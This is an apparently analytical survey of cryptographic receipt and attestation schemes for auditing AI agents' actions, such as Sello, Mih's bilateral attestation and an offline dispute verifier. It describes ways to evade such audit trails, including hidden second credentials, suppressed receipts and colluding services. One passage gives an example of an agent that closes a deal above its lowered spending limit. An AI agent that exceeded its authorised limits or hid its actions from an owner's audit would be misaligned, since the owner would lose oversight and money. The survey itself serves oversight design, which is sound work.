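### Why revocation uses the log's time

If a thief steals the supplier's signing key, the school has to know which receipts to stop trusting. Sello's registry therefore lists each revoked key with its time of revocation. The school rejects a receipt signed with a revoked key if the log added the receipt at or after that time.

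Suppose the thief copies the key on 1 June and the supplier revokes it on 10 June. On 12 June, the thief signs a receipt for an order that never happened and backdates it to 20 May. The school rejects the receipt because the log added it on 12 June, after the revocation. A genuine receipt that the log added in May remains valid.

Forgeries that reach the log between 1 and 10 June still pass, a weakness Figuera accepts. Once the supplier knew when the theft occurred, it could move the revocation time back to 1 June, but that would also invalidate the genuine receipts from those nine days. An owner may also use a copy of the registry that is up to 24 hours old, so the school could accept a forgery for up to a day after the revocation. The rule also depends on the log's timestamps being correct.

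### What the benchmarks measure

Figuera measured how long the cryptography took on one Apple M2 laptop with other programs running. The test program used a built-in mock log instead of a public log, so the measurements include no network delay. The main results come from ten runs of 1,000 receipts each.

A signed envelope is 467 bytes regardless of the order's size, because the order appears only as a hash. The median time to create a receipt was 0.45 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% took at least 1.5 milliseconds. The median time to verify one was 0.28 milliseconds. Verifying receipts in batches took an average of 0.32 milliseconds each, so an owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of processor time.

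This overhead is small for a furniture supplier. A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would spend 0.45 seconds of processor time on receipts every second, or nearly half of one core, which is manageable but not negligible.

Submitting a receipt to a real log would take longer. Figuera suggests that services reply to the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This keeps the call fast, but it means the supplier accepts the order before any log has the receipt. If the supplier's server crashes in between, the receipt could be lost.

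The benchmarks don't test security. Figuera argues for the security properties informally and reports no attack tests on a running system. Sello's README lists proof checking against the live Rekor log and management of service identities in production as future work. The reference software therefore does not yet show that the public, witnessed log works as designed.

### Actions that leave no receipt

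An agent that deletes local files, or buys from a supplier that doesn't use Sello, produces no receipts. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it one of the design's most basic limitations.

Even a service that uses Sello may not sign for everything. Developers add Sello to one tool at a time, and its README uses the example of a tool that creates calendar events. If the calendar's developers stopped there, the owner would get receipts for new events but not for deleted ones. Similarly, a supplier could sign for orders placed through its agent interface but not through its web shop.

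Figuera sketches a partial remedy but hasn't built it. Services designated in the token would publish a signed heartbeat every few seconds, whether or not the agent had called them. If a heartbeat went missing, the owner would know that something had blocked the records. However, the deployer may be able to block heartbeats too, and the owner would learn nothing from regular heartbeats about calls to services that weren't designated.

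### A credential the owner does not know

The school can miss receipts even when every service signs. Suppose the software company opens a second account with the supplier, gets a new token for it and has the agent order another 360 chairs. The supplier signs a receipt and publishes it as usual, but the school has never seen the new token, so it can't compute the hash it needs to find the receipt.

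Downloading the entire log wouldn't solve this. The school would see the entry, but nothing in its header would link it to the school's agent. The school couldn't decrypt the entry either, because the supplier would have encrypted it to whatever key was in the new token, probably the company's own.

Stolen credentials, like those used in the Hugging Face intrusion, have the same effect, because the receipts go to the people whose tokens the agent stole. If a credential had no owner's key, the service would have no one to encrypt a receipt for.

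This can happen without any dishonesty, because many issuers replace tokens regularly and every new token has a different hash. The school would need a copy of each one, preferably from the issuer rather than the company. Even a complete list from the issuer would omit tokens for any account the company had opened elsewhere.

Figuera does not list this problem among the known attacks, but assumes a fully hostile deployer, who could easily exploit it. It may be the most important weakness in the design for an owner who worries about hidden orders, because the deployer needs only a second account.

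### Dishonest services and repeated receipts

A supplier that colludes with the software company can sign a receipt for an order that the agent never placed, and both could profit when the school pays the invoice. The receipt would pass every check. Figuera suggests looking for receipts from other services that should have been involved in the same event. An invented chair order would have only the supplier's receipt, without those from a bank and a haulier that a real order might also produce. This works only if the bank and the haulier use Sello and the school knows which receipts to expect. Figuera presents it as an additional safeguard, not a cryptographic guarantee.

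A service can also publish the same event twice. HPKE uses fresh randomness each time, so the two envelopes have different bytes. The owner is therefore supposed to treat receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token hash, time (to the second), action type, and input and output hashes.

This rule works for accidental duplicates but does little against a dishonest supplier, which can put a later time in the second receipt to make it look like a new order. It could also merge two genuine calls if an agent made the same request twice within a second and got the same response.

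### Who can read a receipt

Encryption protects the order's details but not everything about it.

| Reader | What the reader can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the log | Which service signed, when the log added the entry, and which entries share a token | The action, and whose agent it was |
| Anyone who also has the token | Which entries belong to that agent | The action |
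| The owner, with the private key | The type of action, its time, and the hashes of the input and output | The full input and output, unless somebody kept them |
| An arbitrator without the owner's help | That the service signed the entry and the log included it | The action |

The public can therefore count how many agent calls a supplier signs for. If the school's agent uses the same token with several suppliers, each of them can look up the token's hash and see which rivals the agent has called. Figuera requires tokens to include at least 128 bits of randomness so that outsiders can't guess them, but services that receive a token can still look it up. Private information retrieval, a technique for querying a database without revealing the query, might reduce this leak, though Figuera says it would add significant overhead.

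An owner who loses their private key can no longer read any past receipts. Anyone who steals the key can read all of them, because the log is public and its entries are permanent.

An arbitrator can check the signature on a receipt but needs the owner's help to read the body. According to Sello's README, the owner can delegate a separate viewing key. Figuera also suggests encrypting each receipt to both the owner and a regulator, so the regulator could read it without asking the owner, but has not implemented this.

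The need for the owner's cooperation matters in the bearings dispute because company A is both deployer and owner. Suppose B had published a Sello receipt when the order arrived. If A decrypts it and the hash matches an order for 100, B can't credibly claim to have received 1,000, which would expose B if somebody there had changed the quantity later. If the hash matches an order for 1,000, A has a reason not to decrypt the receipt, although the arbitrator could draw conclusions from a refusal. Even a decrypted receipt would show only what B claimed on the day of the order, so it would be much weaker evidence for B than an order with A's signature.

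An arbitrator may also need the evidence years later. The kind of offline review that Alshammari and Bahsi describe would require the owner to save the envelope, the inclusion proof, the co-signed checkpoint, the registry entry and the order while all of them were still available.

### Ten receipts out of twenty

Suppose the log has twenty receipts for the school's agent and returns only ten. Each has a valid signature and inclusion proof, and the school has no sign that the other ten exist. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that the log has returned every entry that matches a search.

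The cause may be a dishonest operator or a fault in the index, a separate table used to search the log. Figuera notes that Rekor doesn't index arbitrary header values, so it may not support searches by token hash without extra software. The school could also have queried a different log from the one the supplier used.

Figuera describes three ways to close this gap, none of which the current version of Sello provides.

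The log's operator could sign a statement that the log's answer includes every matching entry up to a given tree size. The school would have to trust the statement at first, but if the supplier later produced a missing entry from that period, the school could prove that the operator had signed a false statement.

Alternatively, the school could download the full log and search it. It could then recompute the Merkle root and compare it with the one the witnesses co-signed, so the operator couldn't hide anything. At 467 bytes each, 100 million envelopes would take up about 47 gigabytes, which would be manageable for a company but difficult for a school.

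Services could also submit every receipt to several independent logs, so that one dishonest log operator couldn't hide a receipt. This multiplies the work for the services, which gain nothing from it.

Even with perfect retrieval, the school would have only the receipts that services had published under tokens it knew about, so its record of what the agent did would still be incomplete.

### Signet in the comparison table

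In a table, Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems on the four properties. Sello has all four, and the other systems together get one "yes" and two "partial" ratings. The properties are Sello's design goals, so this result is unsurprising, and the table shows how the systems differ rather than which is best. At least one of its entries is questionable.

That entry concerns Signet, an open-source tool that signs an agent's tool calls and stores the receipts in a hash-chained log. The table lists version 0.10 as lacking receiver-side signing. But Sello's README describes Signet as co-signing responses from MCP servers, and instead criticises it for keeping the receipts in storage the operator controls.

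An early README for Signet described the tool as "agent-side only" and listed server receipts as planned. A later README from Prismer-AI, Signet's developer, dates server co-signing to version 0.4, well before the version in Figuera's table. A server can verify the agent's signed request, run the tool, and sign the agent's receipt together with its own response. The server's signature can also cover the outcome, such as "executed", "failed" or "rejected". If the supplier ran this server and held its key, the result would be receiver-side attestation.

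Signet can also produce receipts with two signatures through a proxy that the deployer places between its agent and an unmodified server. The proxy signs with both an agent key and a "server" key. By default it generates a temporary server key, though the deployer can supply a permanent one. Both keys are on the deployer's side, so the second signature adds no independent evidence of what the server received, and Figuera's "no" is correct for this setup.

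A rating of "partial" would have been fairer, since the answer depends on who runs the server. The README for version 0.11 of Prismer-AI's *signet* recommends co-signed responses "when you control both sides", so the same organisation may be on both sides of many of these receipts. Signet also stores its receipts locally and does not publish them, which supports Figuera's broader claim that no other system in the comparison combines all four properties.

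### Why a supplier would sign

Figuera says Sello has no adopters in 2026 and concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The owner gets most of the benefit, while the service has to install the software, protect another key and reveal how many agent calls it handles. The service also creates evidence that a customer could use against it. Figuera suggests three incentives that might change this.

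#### A legal duty

The first is regulation, especially the European Union's AI Act. Figuera cites Article 12, which requires automatic logging in high-risk AI systems, and Article 26, which requires deployers to keep the logs. High-risk systems are those the Act regulates most strictly, such as tools for screening job applicants. An agent that buys chairs would probably not count as high-risk.

More importantly, these duties fall on deployers and providers, not on the receiver. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, places a similar duty on providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market. A furniture supplier that only receives an order is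 neither a deployer nor a provider. Its receipts also couldn't replace the logs that the Act requires, because the AI system doesn't generate them.

The duties also apply later than planned when Figuera wrote. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amended the Act to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include all three articles, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The law firm VdA says the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

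In the meantime, software developers are preparing to meet the logging rules with sender-side records. Prismer-AI advertises Signet's audit trail as satisfying Article 12, but cautions that compliance depends on how a customer deploys it. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) adapts Farley's gateway receipts to Articles 12 and 26 and to several American laws. It is an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing, and version 07 dates from July 2026. The profile requires several features that Farley leaves optional, including the payload hash and the hash chain, and adds an outside timestamp. It is written for deployers and does not establish whether the other party interpreted the same bytes the same way.

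The Act therefore gives deployers a reason to improve their own logs but gives suppliers no reason to sign anything. A legislator could require receivers to issue receipts. The Commission could instead specify a receipt format, as Figuera hopes, but a format alone would not require suppliers to issue receipts.

#### Payment

Figuera also suggests that a service be paid only after it issues a receipt. This gives the right party an incentive, because suppliers want to be paid. A payment company could check a receipt's signature and inclusion proof without being able to read the order.

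However, the payment company couldn't tell whether the encrypted body was accurate, so a careless supplier could publish worthless receipts and still get paid. Payment also doesn't help with free services, such as the Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent accessed in June. And the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist yet. *Cedulon* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft on receipts for agent spending, identifies an interoperable audit layer as the missing part of today's agent payment systems. Its version 08 is from September.

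#### A trust premium

Owners might also prefer suppliers that sign, or pay them more. This could happen first in trades where disputed orders are expensive. However, customers would have to understand what the receipts prove, and a supplier that adopted Sello early would bear the cost before many customers understood this. Figuera expects this route to be slow.

Payment seems the most promising of the three because a few large payment companies could require receipts from many suppliers at once. It would still leave most of an agent's unpaid actions without a record.

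### Proving what a server sent without its cooperation

TLSNotary and DECO avoid the adoption problem because they work with unmodified servers. Both build on TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Because both ends of a TLS connection share its keys, the client's transcript normally proves nothing. Both systems change this by splitting the client's keys between the client and a verifier.

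If the school acted as the verifier for the chair order, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. The software company's client and the school jointly carry out the client's half of the TLS handshake. They use secure multi-party computation, which lets them compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Each ends up with only a share of the keys.
2. The client sends the order. To the supplier's server, this looks like an ordinary connection.
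3. The server sends its encrypted response. The client commits to the data it received before it gets the key material it would need to forge a different response.
4. The client shows the school the relevant part of the response, such as "400 chairs", and proves that it matches the commitment.

The school identifies the supplier from its normal web certificate, so it doesn't need Sello's registry of service keys. In TLSNotary, the verifier can also act as a notary that signs a statement for others to check later. DECO, which Fan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2020, adds zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact about data without revealing the data. The client could use them to show that the order was for more than a hundred chairs without revealing the price.

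These proofs establish what the server sent, not whether it was true. If the supplier's server confirms forty chairs but its database has four hundred, the proof records the wrong number, forty. If the server replies only "order accepted", its response is no evidence of the quantity.

The verifier must also take part while the connection is open, so neither system can help with an order from last month. The joint computation takes extra time and data, both of which grow with the size of the exchange. A third party who relies on a notary's statement has to trust that the notary didn't collude with the client, because together they hold all the keys needed to forge a response. The school avoids this risk by acting as verifier itself, but an arbitrator would then have to trust the school.

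The biggest limitation for the school is that the client, which the software company controls, must cooperate. The company could let the school verify the order for forty chairs while placing a second order for 360 over an ordinary connection. With Sello, an honest supplier would at least publish a receipt for the second order, although the school could find it only if it knew the token.

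## Records signed by both organisations

When company A sends company B a signed order, B can use the signature to prove that A sent it. A needs a receipt signed by B to prove that B received the order. Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou (2002) call these evidence of origin and evidence of receipt in *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols*. A non-repudiation protocol has to produce both so that neither party can later deny its part in the exchange.

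Business messaging standards such as AS2 and AS4 already provide signed receipts. In *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, Mih (2026) objects that these receipts show only that a message arrived, not what the receiver's agent did about it, and proposes an exchange that covers both. The proposal, draft-mih-agent-bilateral-attestation, is an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing. The latest version, 01, is dated 19 July 2026 and doesn't yet specify how to encode the messages, so two companies couldn't build compatible software from the draft alone.

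### The exchange, step by step

Suppose A's agent orders 1,000 bearings from B's agent.

1. A signs a request attestation. It describes the order and its terms, names B, and includes a hash of the request, a nonce, a timestamp and the period for which the request is valid.
2. B verifies A's organisational identity and runs its own fixed rules on the order, such as a credit limit.
3. B signs an action attestation, which refers to A's request by its hash, gives the result of each rule and states the outcome. The possible outcomes are executed, blocked, denied, timeout, errored, deferred, expired and escalated.
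4. Each company signs an acknowledgement that it received the other's attestation.

An acknowledgement doesn't express agreement. If A thinks B was wrong to refuse the order, A acknowledges the refusal and disputes it in a separate, linked record.

Mih requires B to run its rules at the point where the order would take effect, not where the message enters B's network. Suppose A orders 100 bearings, B's web server checks the order, and a faulty connector inside B then changes the quantity to 1,000. The web server's check would miss the change. If B checks at the order database instead, the order won't match the hash in A's request, and B has to refuse it. The same check catches a change made by a connector on A's side after A has signed. It would also reject a harmless change of format, so A has to sign the order in the form that B will check.

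### Which denials the signatures defeat

| Later claim | Evidence against it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A says it ordered 100, after signing for 1,000 | A's request attestation | B |
| B says the order was for 1,000, after A signed for 100 | B's action attestation, which refers to the request for 100 | A |
| B says it never received the order | B's action attestation | A |
| A says B never answered | A's acknowledgement | B |

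The second and third rows list what A gains beyond what signing its order alone would give it. B might still claim that A placed a second, larger order, but if B accepts only signed orders, it would have to produce that order with A's signature too.

B may sign only one action attestation per request. If B's system processes one order twice by mistake, B can't justify the second shipment with the same request. If A's agent gets no reply and orders again, the second request has its own nonce, and B can show that A signed both.

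### Refusals and missing rule results

Suppose B limits new customers to 500 bearings. When A's agent asks for 1,000, B signs an attestation that gives the outcome as "denied" and identifies the rule the order broke, and A acknowledges the attestation. Mih treats this as a completed exchange. B can show an auditor that its limit worked, and A can show that it placed the order and B turned it down.

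A has little reason to acknowledge a refusal, though. B could show other companies a series of acknowledged refusals as proof that A's agents keep making improper requests, and Mih expects these records to affect reputations.

B's attestation must also contain a hash of the full set of rules in force, including their limits, and a result for every rule. Each result is pass, fail or not evaluated, with a reason. Suppose the rules cover A's credit, B's stock and unusually large orders. If B shipped 1,000 bearings even though the order failed the third rule, it might want to report only the first two results, but a reader with the rule set would see that one was missing. The hash also stops B from later claiming that its limit was 2,000.

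A reader needs the rule set as well as the hash to detect selective reporting, because a hash doesn't list the rules, although Mih writes that anyone with the hash can do so. B could also leave an awkward rule out of the set or record a false pass. Mih recommends, but doesn't require, another hash covering the data that each rule used, such as A's credit balance, so that an auditor could check the data later. Mih uses "completeness" to mean that B reports the result of every rule it applied to one order, not that the records include every order.

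### A company that cannot sign

It will be years before many companies can sign requests. If A can't sign, B may still accept the order, provided B's policy explicitly allows it. B then signs its own attestation and adds a marker of reduced assurance in place of A's signature. B's only evidence of the quantity ordered is then its own statement, as with any receipt that only the receiver signs.

A dishonest buyer therefore has a reason to pretend that it can't sign. Mih calls this a downgrade attack and forbids B from treating a missing signature as permission to go ahead. The marker shows that A's signature is missing, but not whether A was unable or unwilling to sign. B would be sensible to insist on a signature for a large order from a new customer.

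### Unconfirmed delivery, timeout and refusal to sign

Mih defines three other markers for exchanges in which A signs a request and gets no signature back.

| Marker | Situation | What it suggests about B |
|---|---|---|
| `delivery_unconfirmed` | A sent the request but can't confirm that B got it | Very little |
| `counterparty_timeout` | A has confirmation of delivery, but B didn't sign before the request expired | B had the request and didn't answer in time |
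| `countersign_refused` | B got the request and explicitly refused to sign | B knew about the request |

None of these means that B refused the order. B refuses an order by signing a decision to refuse it. If B won't sign anything, A still doesn't know whether the bearings will arrive.

Mih says that A's half of the record, once A has registered it in a transparency log, is evidence that A attempted the order. But registration shows only that the request existed by then, since A could have logged it without sending it. If the order times out, A needs evidence of delivery from somebody else. Mih allows for a relay that forwards sealed messages, issues delivery receipts and publishes hashes of those receipts in a log. B's gateway should countersign the receipts, but a company that won't sign an attestation may not countersign a receipt either.

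### Who signs last

A takes the first risk because it signs first. Once B has the request, it can prove that A ordered 1,000 bearings on certain terms, while A has nothing from B. B could wait to see whether the price of bearings moves before it answers. The expiry date limits the wait, but B dates its own attestation and could backdate it. A transparency log would expose this by showing when B registered the attestation, but Mih only recommends using one.

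Once B's attestation arrives, A can prove what B answered, but B can't prove that A received the answer until A acknowledges it. A could withhold the acknowledgement, claim it never heard back and refuse the delivery because it had bought bearings elsewhere. A's acknowledgement is the last signature that matters, because B's attestation already shows that B had the request. Requiring B to acknowledge the acknowledgement wouldn't help, because A would then depend on B for the final signature.

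### Why the two companies cannot fix this alone

This is the fair-exchange problem. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner set three requirements for a solution. If both parties follow the protocol and want to finish, each must get what the other promised. The protocol must always end for a party that follows it. If one party cheats, the honest party must neither gain nor lose anything valuable.

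As *Fair Exchange in Strand Spaces* (2009) notes, a deterministic protocol can achieve this only with a trusted third party. The basic argument is short. Suppose that a fair protocol with a fixed number of messages and no third party existed, and take the one with the fewest messages:

- The party that sends the last message gets nothing in return for it, so it must already have the other party's signature.
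- It can therefore stop without sending that message. Since the protocol is fair, the other party must already have everything it needs too.
- The last message was then unnecessary, so a shorter fair protocol exists, which contradicts the assumption.

In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved an impossibility result for deterministic protocols. Pagnia and Gärtner (1999) linked the problem to an older result, that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that computers will agree on a value if one of them may crash and messages may take any length of time. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that dishonest parties still need somebody they all trust even when there is a known limit on delays. Protocols that use randomness can reduce the advantage of stopping early, but they need many messages and don't eliminate it.

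### Adding a third party

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, use a third party but give it little to do. Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, set out the steps, which would work as follows for the bearings:

1. A encrypts the order with a key K. It sends B the encrypted order and a label for the exchange, with A's signature on both.
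2. B can't read the order yet. It signs the label and the encrypted order, and sends the signature to A.
3. A signs K and the label and sends them to the third party.
4. The third party signs a confirmation that K belongs to this exchange and puts it in a public directory.
5. A and B each fetch the confirmation, and B uses K to read the order.

If B stops after step 1, it has an order it can't read. If A stops after step 2, it has B's signature on an encrypted order but no confirmation of the key, so it can't prove that B was able to read the order. After step 4, each company can show a judge the other's signature and the confirmation of the key.

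Bella and Paulson checked this with a theorem prover, in a model where any number of parties run the protocol and can quit at any time. They proved that the evidence is valid and that neither side ends up with an advantage. Their basic proofs assume that nobody can interfere with fetching the confirmation. They also note that A's evidence is slightly weaker than B's, because it shows that B could read the order, not that B did. Still, B has a reason to fetch the key, since B couldn't win a dispute without it either.

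In the simplest arrangement, both sides send everything through a third party for every order, which *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) calls "extremely costly". In a later variant of this arrangement, *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (1997), Zhou and Gollmann involve the third party only if one side can't get the evidence it expects. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner call this kind of design "optimistic". In theirs, either party can force a fair ending without the other's cooperation.

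These protocols suit the exchange of an order for a receipt better than they suit Mih's full exchange. B can sign for an encrypted order without reading it, but it has to read the order to check it against a quantity limit. Pagnia and colleagues describe items that a third party can produce if one side stops. A contract could let a third party issue a substitute receipt in this way. The third party couldn't supply the results of B's rules or report what B did unless B had already deposited its signed attestation.

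### What the markers solve

Mih's markers make an unfinished exchange visible, so nobody can pass it off as complete. A can stop waiting once the expiry date passes, and its agent can then order elsewhere without treating B's silence as acceptance.

The markers don't give A the signature that B withheld, and they don't show whether B was dishonest or slow. Pagnia and colleagues explain that if delays have no limit, a waiting party can't tell whether its partner has stopped or the network is slow. They also describe a weaker form of fairness, in which each party can at least prove to a court that it followed the protocol. Mih's exchange doesn't always provide even this. If B says the request never arrived, A's logged copy doesn't prove that A sent it, and B can't prove that it received nothing.

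The transparency log could also be used in a way Mih does not propose. A and B could agree by contract that B's answer counts only once it is in a log that both can read. B could then no longer withhold an acceptance and produce it when the price suited, and A could no longer claim that it had no way to see the answer. The log would serve much the same purpose as the directory in Zhou and Gollmann's protocol. For privacy, Mih advises companies to register hashes instead of readable records. A could not read the answer from a hash, so B would have to log an encrypted copy that A could decrypt. A and B would also have to trust the log's operator to accept entries from both of them.

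### Other arrangements with several signatures

Both signatures on a receipt can come from the same side of a transaction. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format for receipts signed by the agent that made a call and, optionally, by the "caller", the party that delegated the task to the agent. It is also an individual draft with no formal standing, and version 02 dates from June 2026. In the chair example, the agent's signature would come from the software company and the caller's from the school, while the furniture supplier would sign nothing.

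An XAIP receipt is therefore evidence between the owner and the deployer. It contains hashes of the task and the result, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. The agent sends this record to the caller, which can sign it without sharing its private key, or decline. If the caller declines, the agent can still publish the receipt with only its own signature. A caller's signature means that it accepts the record of the delegation, not that it saw the supplier's response or checked the hashes. In the bearings case, company A is both owner and deployer, so both signatures would come from A. xkumakichi warns that two keys under the same operator are not two independent observers.

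XAIP is also awkward for old disputes because a verifier has to use each party's current keys. A genuine receipt could fail the check a year later if the agent's operator had replaced its key. Mih instead recommends checking whether the key was valid when the record entered the log.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the IETF, addresses the simpler problem of identifying automated clients. The client signs its web requests, and the website checks the signatures with the client's published key. The proposal builds on RFC 9421, a standard for signing web messages, which lets the signer choose which parts of a message to cover. An order's quantity is usually in the request body, which the signature protects only if the signer includes a hash of the body in what it signs. A signature that covers only the website's address could help B recognise A's agent but wouldn't prove that A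 ordered 1,000 bearings. Even a signature that covered the quantity would give A no evidence of what B received, because B doesn't have to sign anything in return.

Reid and colleagues suggest a shared audit system for organisations that have agreed on common rules. Each organisation signs the records of what its own agents did, a shared identity system links the agents to the organisations responsible for them, and a tamper-evident log joins the records. A signature shows only that the organisation committed itself to the record and, as they state, "does not prove the action happened".

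This commitment still helps, because neither A nor B could change its account after learning what the other had recorded, but it doesn't settle which of two conflicting records is right. In Mih's exchange, B's attestation refers to the request A signed, so the companies can't complete the exchange with different quantities unless one of them ignores the mismatch.

### Comparing both sides' records of an instruction

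Abak's draft on instructions to stop or restrict agents compares what the sender and the receivers recorded, without requiring them to sign a common exchange. Suppose A discovers that its agent has been ordering too many bearings, and tells both B's order system and a payment company to stop accepting the agent's requests. Abak treats this as two obligations, one for each recipient, and gives each a separate result.

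| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The recipient's record matches the instruction |
| Explicit failure | Positive evidence shows that this delivery failed |
| Unconfirmed | No matching record has arrived by the deadline |
| Substitution | Both sides have a record, but the contents differ |
| Conflict | Records contradict each other and the rules can't resolve it |
| Invalid | A required record is malformed or fails verification |
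| Indeterminate | The evidence is insufficient for some other reason |

The number of obligations must equal the sum of the seven results. If B confirms and the payment company sends nothing, the report has one confirmed and one unconfirmed result, and A can't claim that the instruction reached everyone. Abak requires A to fix the list of recipients before looking at the replies. Otherwise, A could leave out the payment company after it failed to answer, and the totals would still add up.

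The list may be incomplete. If the agent can also pay through a second company that A forgot, both listed recipients could confirm the instruction while the agent kept ordering. A full set of confirmations shows that the instruction reached everyone on the list, but not that the list covered every route. Abak therefore requires every result to come with a statement of how far the evidence supports the wider claim.

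The label "Substitution" best fits the bearings dispute, although it doesn't show who changed the order. "Confirmed" means only that the recipient received the instruction, not that the recipient applied it. Abak has so far reported only partial experiments of his own and is looking for independent implementations.

### Limits that remain with two signatures

Requiring both signatures does not stop A and B from colluding to create a false record, and a Sello receipt has the same weakness. A and B could invent an order for 1,000 bearings to make B's sales look better to a lender, and every signature and log entry would verify. xkumakichi acknowledges this limit for XAIP, and it also applies to Mih's exchange.

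Mih's exchange can also leave out the owner. In the chair example, the software company controls the agent, so its key would probably sign the request. The supplier and the software company would then have evidence against each other, but the record would have no signature from the school. Mih allows a request to refer to a delegation receipt like the one Nelson proposes. That receipt would show what the school had authorised, provided it set a limit on quantity or spending.

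The signatures also depend on the link between a key and an organisation. Mih requires each company to have a credential that the other can check without relying on the first company's systems, and doesn't let either company simply trust the first key the other uses. However, the draft lets the companies choose the certificate authority or registry. If a fraudster obtained a credential in A's name, B could have a correctly signed record of an order that A never placed.

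Even if both companies are honest and correctly identified, they may mean different things by the same record. Company A might order 1,000 single bearings while Company B reads the order as 1,000 packs of ten. The hashes would match, because both companies signed the same bytes. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations agree in advance on what terms such as "place order" and "delivery" mean. Units of quantity would belong in that agreement too.

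"Executed" in B's attestation is also only B's account of what it did. B might enter the order correctly and then send 100 bearings because of a warehouse mistake. A's acknowledgement wouldn't reveal the mistake, because A signs it when it receives the attestation, not the goods.

A's signature can bind A to a mistake by its own agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that may spend up to $20,000 on servers. Its principal meant to allow only $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiations, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one. With Mih's exchange, the seller would have valid proof of the purchase, which would make it harder for the buyer to get out of the deal. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents confirm the terms before either commits, and that the deal take effect only after a cooling-off period in which people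 on either side can stop it.

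## A verifier for disputes after the event

Suppose both organisations kept their signatures and the dispute reaches an arbitrator a year later. The arbitrator has signed messages, log proofs and perhaps receipts, and must decide what they prove. Alshammari and Bahsi wrote an offline verifier for this job that works only from saved files. Their preprint appeared in August 2026, and a later revision corrected the verifier and added experiments.

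The test case is an invented healthcare workflow with four messages. A general practitioner's agent refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI, the imaging lab's agent returns the result, and an agent then submits a claim to the patient's insurer.

### What a bundle contains

Each message has its own evidence bundle, because a dispute usually concerns one action rather than the whole workflow. A bundle can contain the following evidence.

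| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's signature | The sender's key signed exactly this message | Whether anyone logged or received it |
| An inclusion proof and the log's signed checkpoint | The log contained the message's hash at that checkpoint | Whether the receiver got the message |
| A witness's signature on the checkpoint | The holder of a known witness key endorsed the checkpoint | Whether the log's operator was showing someone else a different log |
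| A continuity proof between two checkpoints | The later log extends the earlier one | Whether the log and the witness colluded |
| Checkpoint context, a journal of witnessed checkpoints | This checkpoint appears in the journal | Whether the log grew without deletions |
| A chain of signed permissions | The agent had authority to act for somebody else | Whether it finished the task |
| A receipt signed by the receiver | The receiver acknowledged this message | What the receiver did next |

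Verifying an insurance claim takes more than verifying the other three messages, because the claim depends on the MRI result. The reviewer must also have the bundle for that result, and the verifier checks both bundles.

Someone has to create most of this evidence when the message is exchanged. If the insurer never signed a receipt, a reviewer will not find one in the bundle a year later.

### How the verifier decides

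The reviewer gives the verifier a policy, which is a list of required checks. Five are compulsory: the format of the bundle, the hash of the message's contents, the sender's signature, the inclusion proof and the signature on the checkpoint. The policy can add checks on the witness, the journal, continuity, delegation and the receipt. Write C(P) for all the checks that policy P requires. The verifier accepts bundle B under this rule:

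Accept(B, P) if and only if every check in C(P) succeeds on B

The verifier rejects a bundle at the first failed check and reports only that check. If a bundle had a forged witness signature and no receipt, the verifier would report only the forged signature.

The policy has to come from the reviewer. If the sender could choose it, a sender without a receipt would choose a policy that doesn't require one.

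The verifier returns "reject" for both forged and missing evidence, but gives a different reason for each. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), another offline verifier for agent messages, has a separate verdict, "inconclusive", for evidence that is well formed but incomplete. That label seems better for non-specialist arbitrators, who could easily misread a rejection for lack of a receipt as meaning that the message never arrived.

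A policy could instead demand evidence of a minimum strength. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling purchases made by agents, ranks evidence in classes that run from an agent's unsigned report up to a cryptographic proof. But strong evidence may not settle a dispute over receipt, since a witness's signature on a checkpoint can be beyond doubt and still not show that the insurer got the claim. A list of named checks avoids this problem, but it omits whether the signer has a stake in the outcome, which *RAILS* considers. Its class for outside receipts covers only systems with no such stake, so an insurer in a dispute over its own claim would not qualify.

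### One insurance claim under two policies

Suppose a clinic's agent submits the claim for the MRI scan, and the insurer later denies having received it. The clinic's bundle has the agent's signature, the log evidence, the chain of permissions and the bundle for the scan result. It has no receipt. The reviewer tries two policies:

- C(P₁) = the five compulsory checks and the delegation check
- C(P₂) = C(P₁) and the receipt check

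The verifier accepts the bundle under P₁ because it passes every check, but rejects the same files under P₂ because the receipt check fails. Both verdicts are right. Acceptance under P₁ means that the clinic's key signed the claim, the log contained it, and the agent had permission to submit it. The insurer can concede all of this and still deny receiving the claim.

Alshammari and Bahsi also separate accepting a bundle from supporting a particular claim about the event. Write R(c) for the checks that claim c depends on:

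Supports(B, P, c) only if R(c) ⊆ C(P) and every check in R(c) succeeds on B

Suppose the clinic finds a valid receipt and adds it to the bundle. The verifier accepts the new bundle under both policies, but only acceptance under P₂ supports the claim that the insurer acknowledged the message, because P₁ doesn't require a check of the receipt. Anyone who quotes "accepted" in a dispute must therefore also say which policy the reviewer applied.

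### Why a log entry is not a receipt

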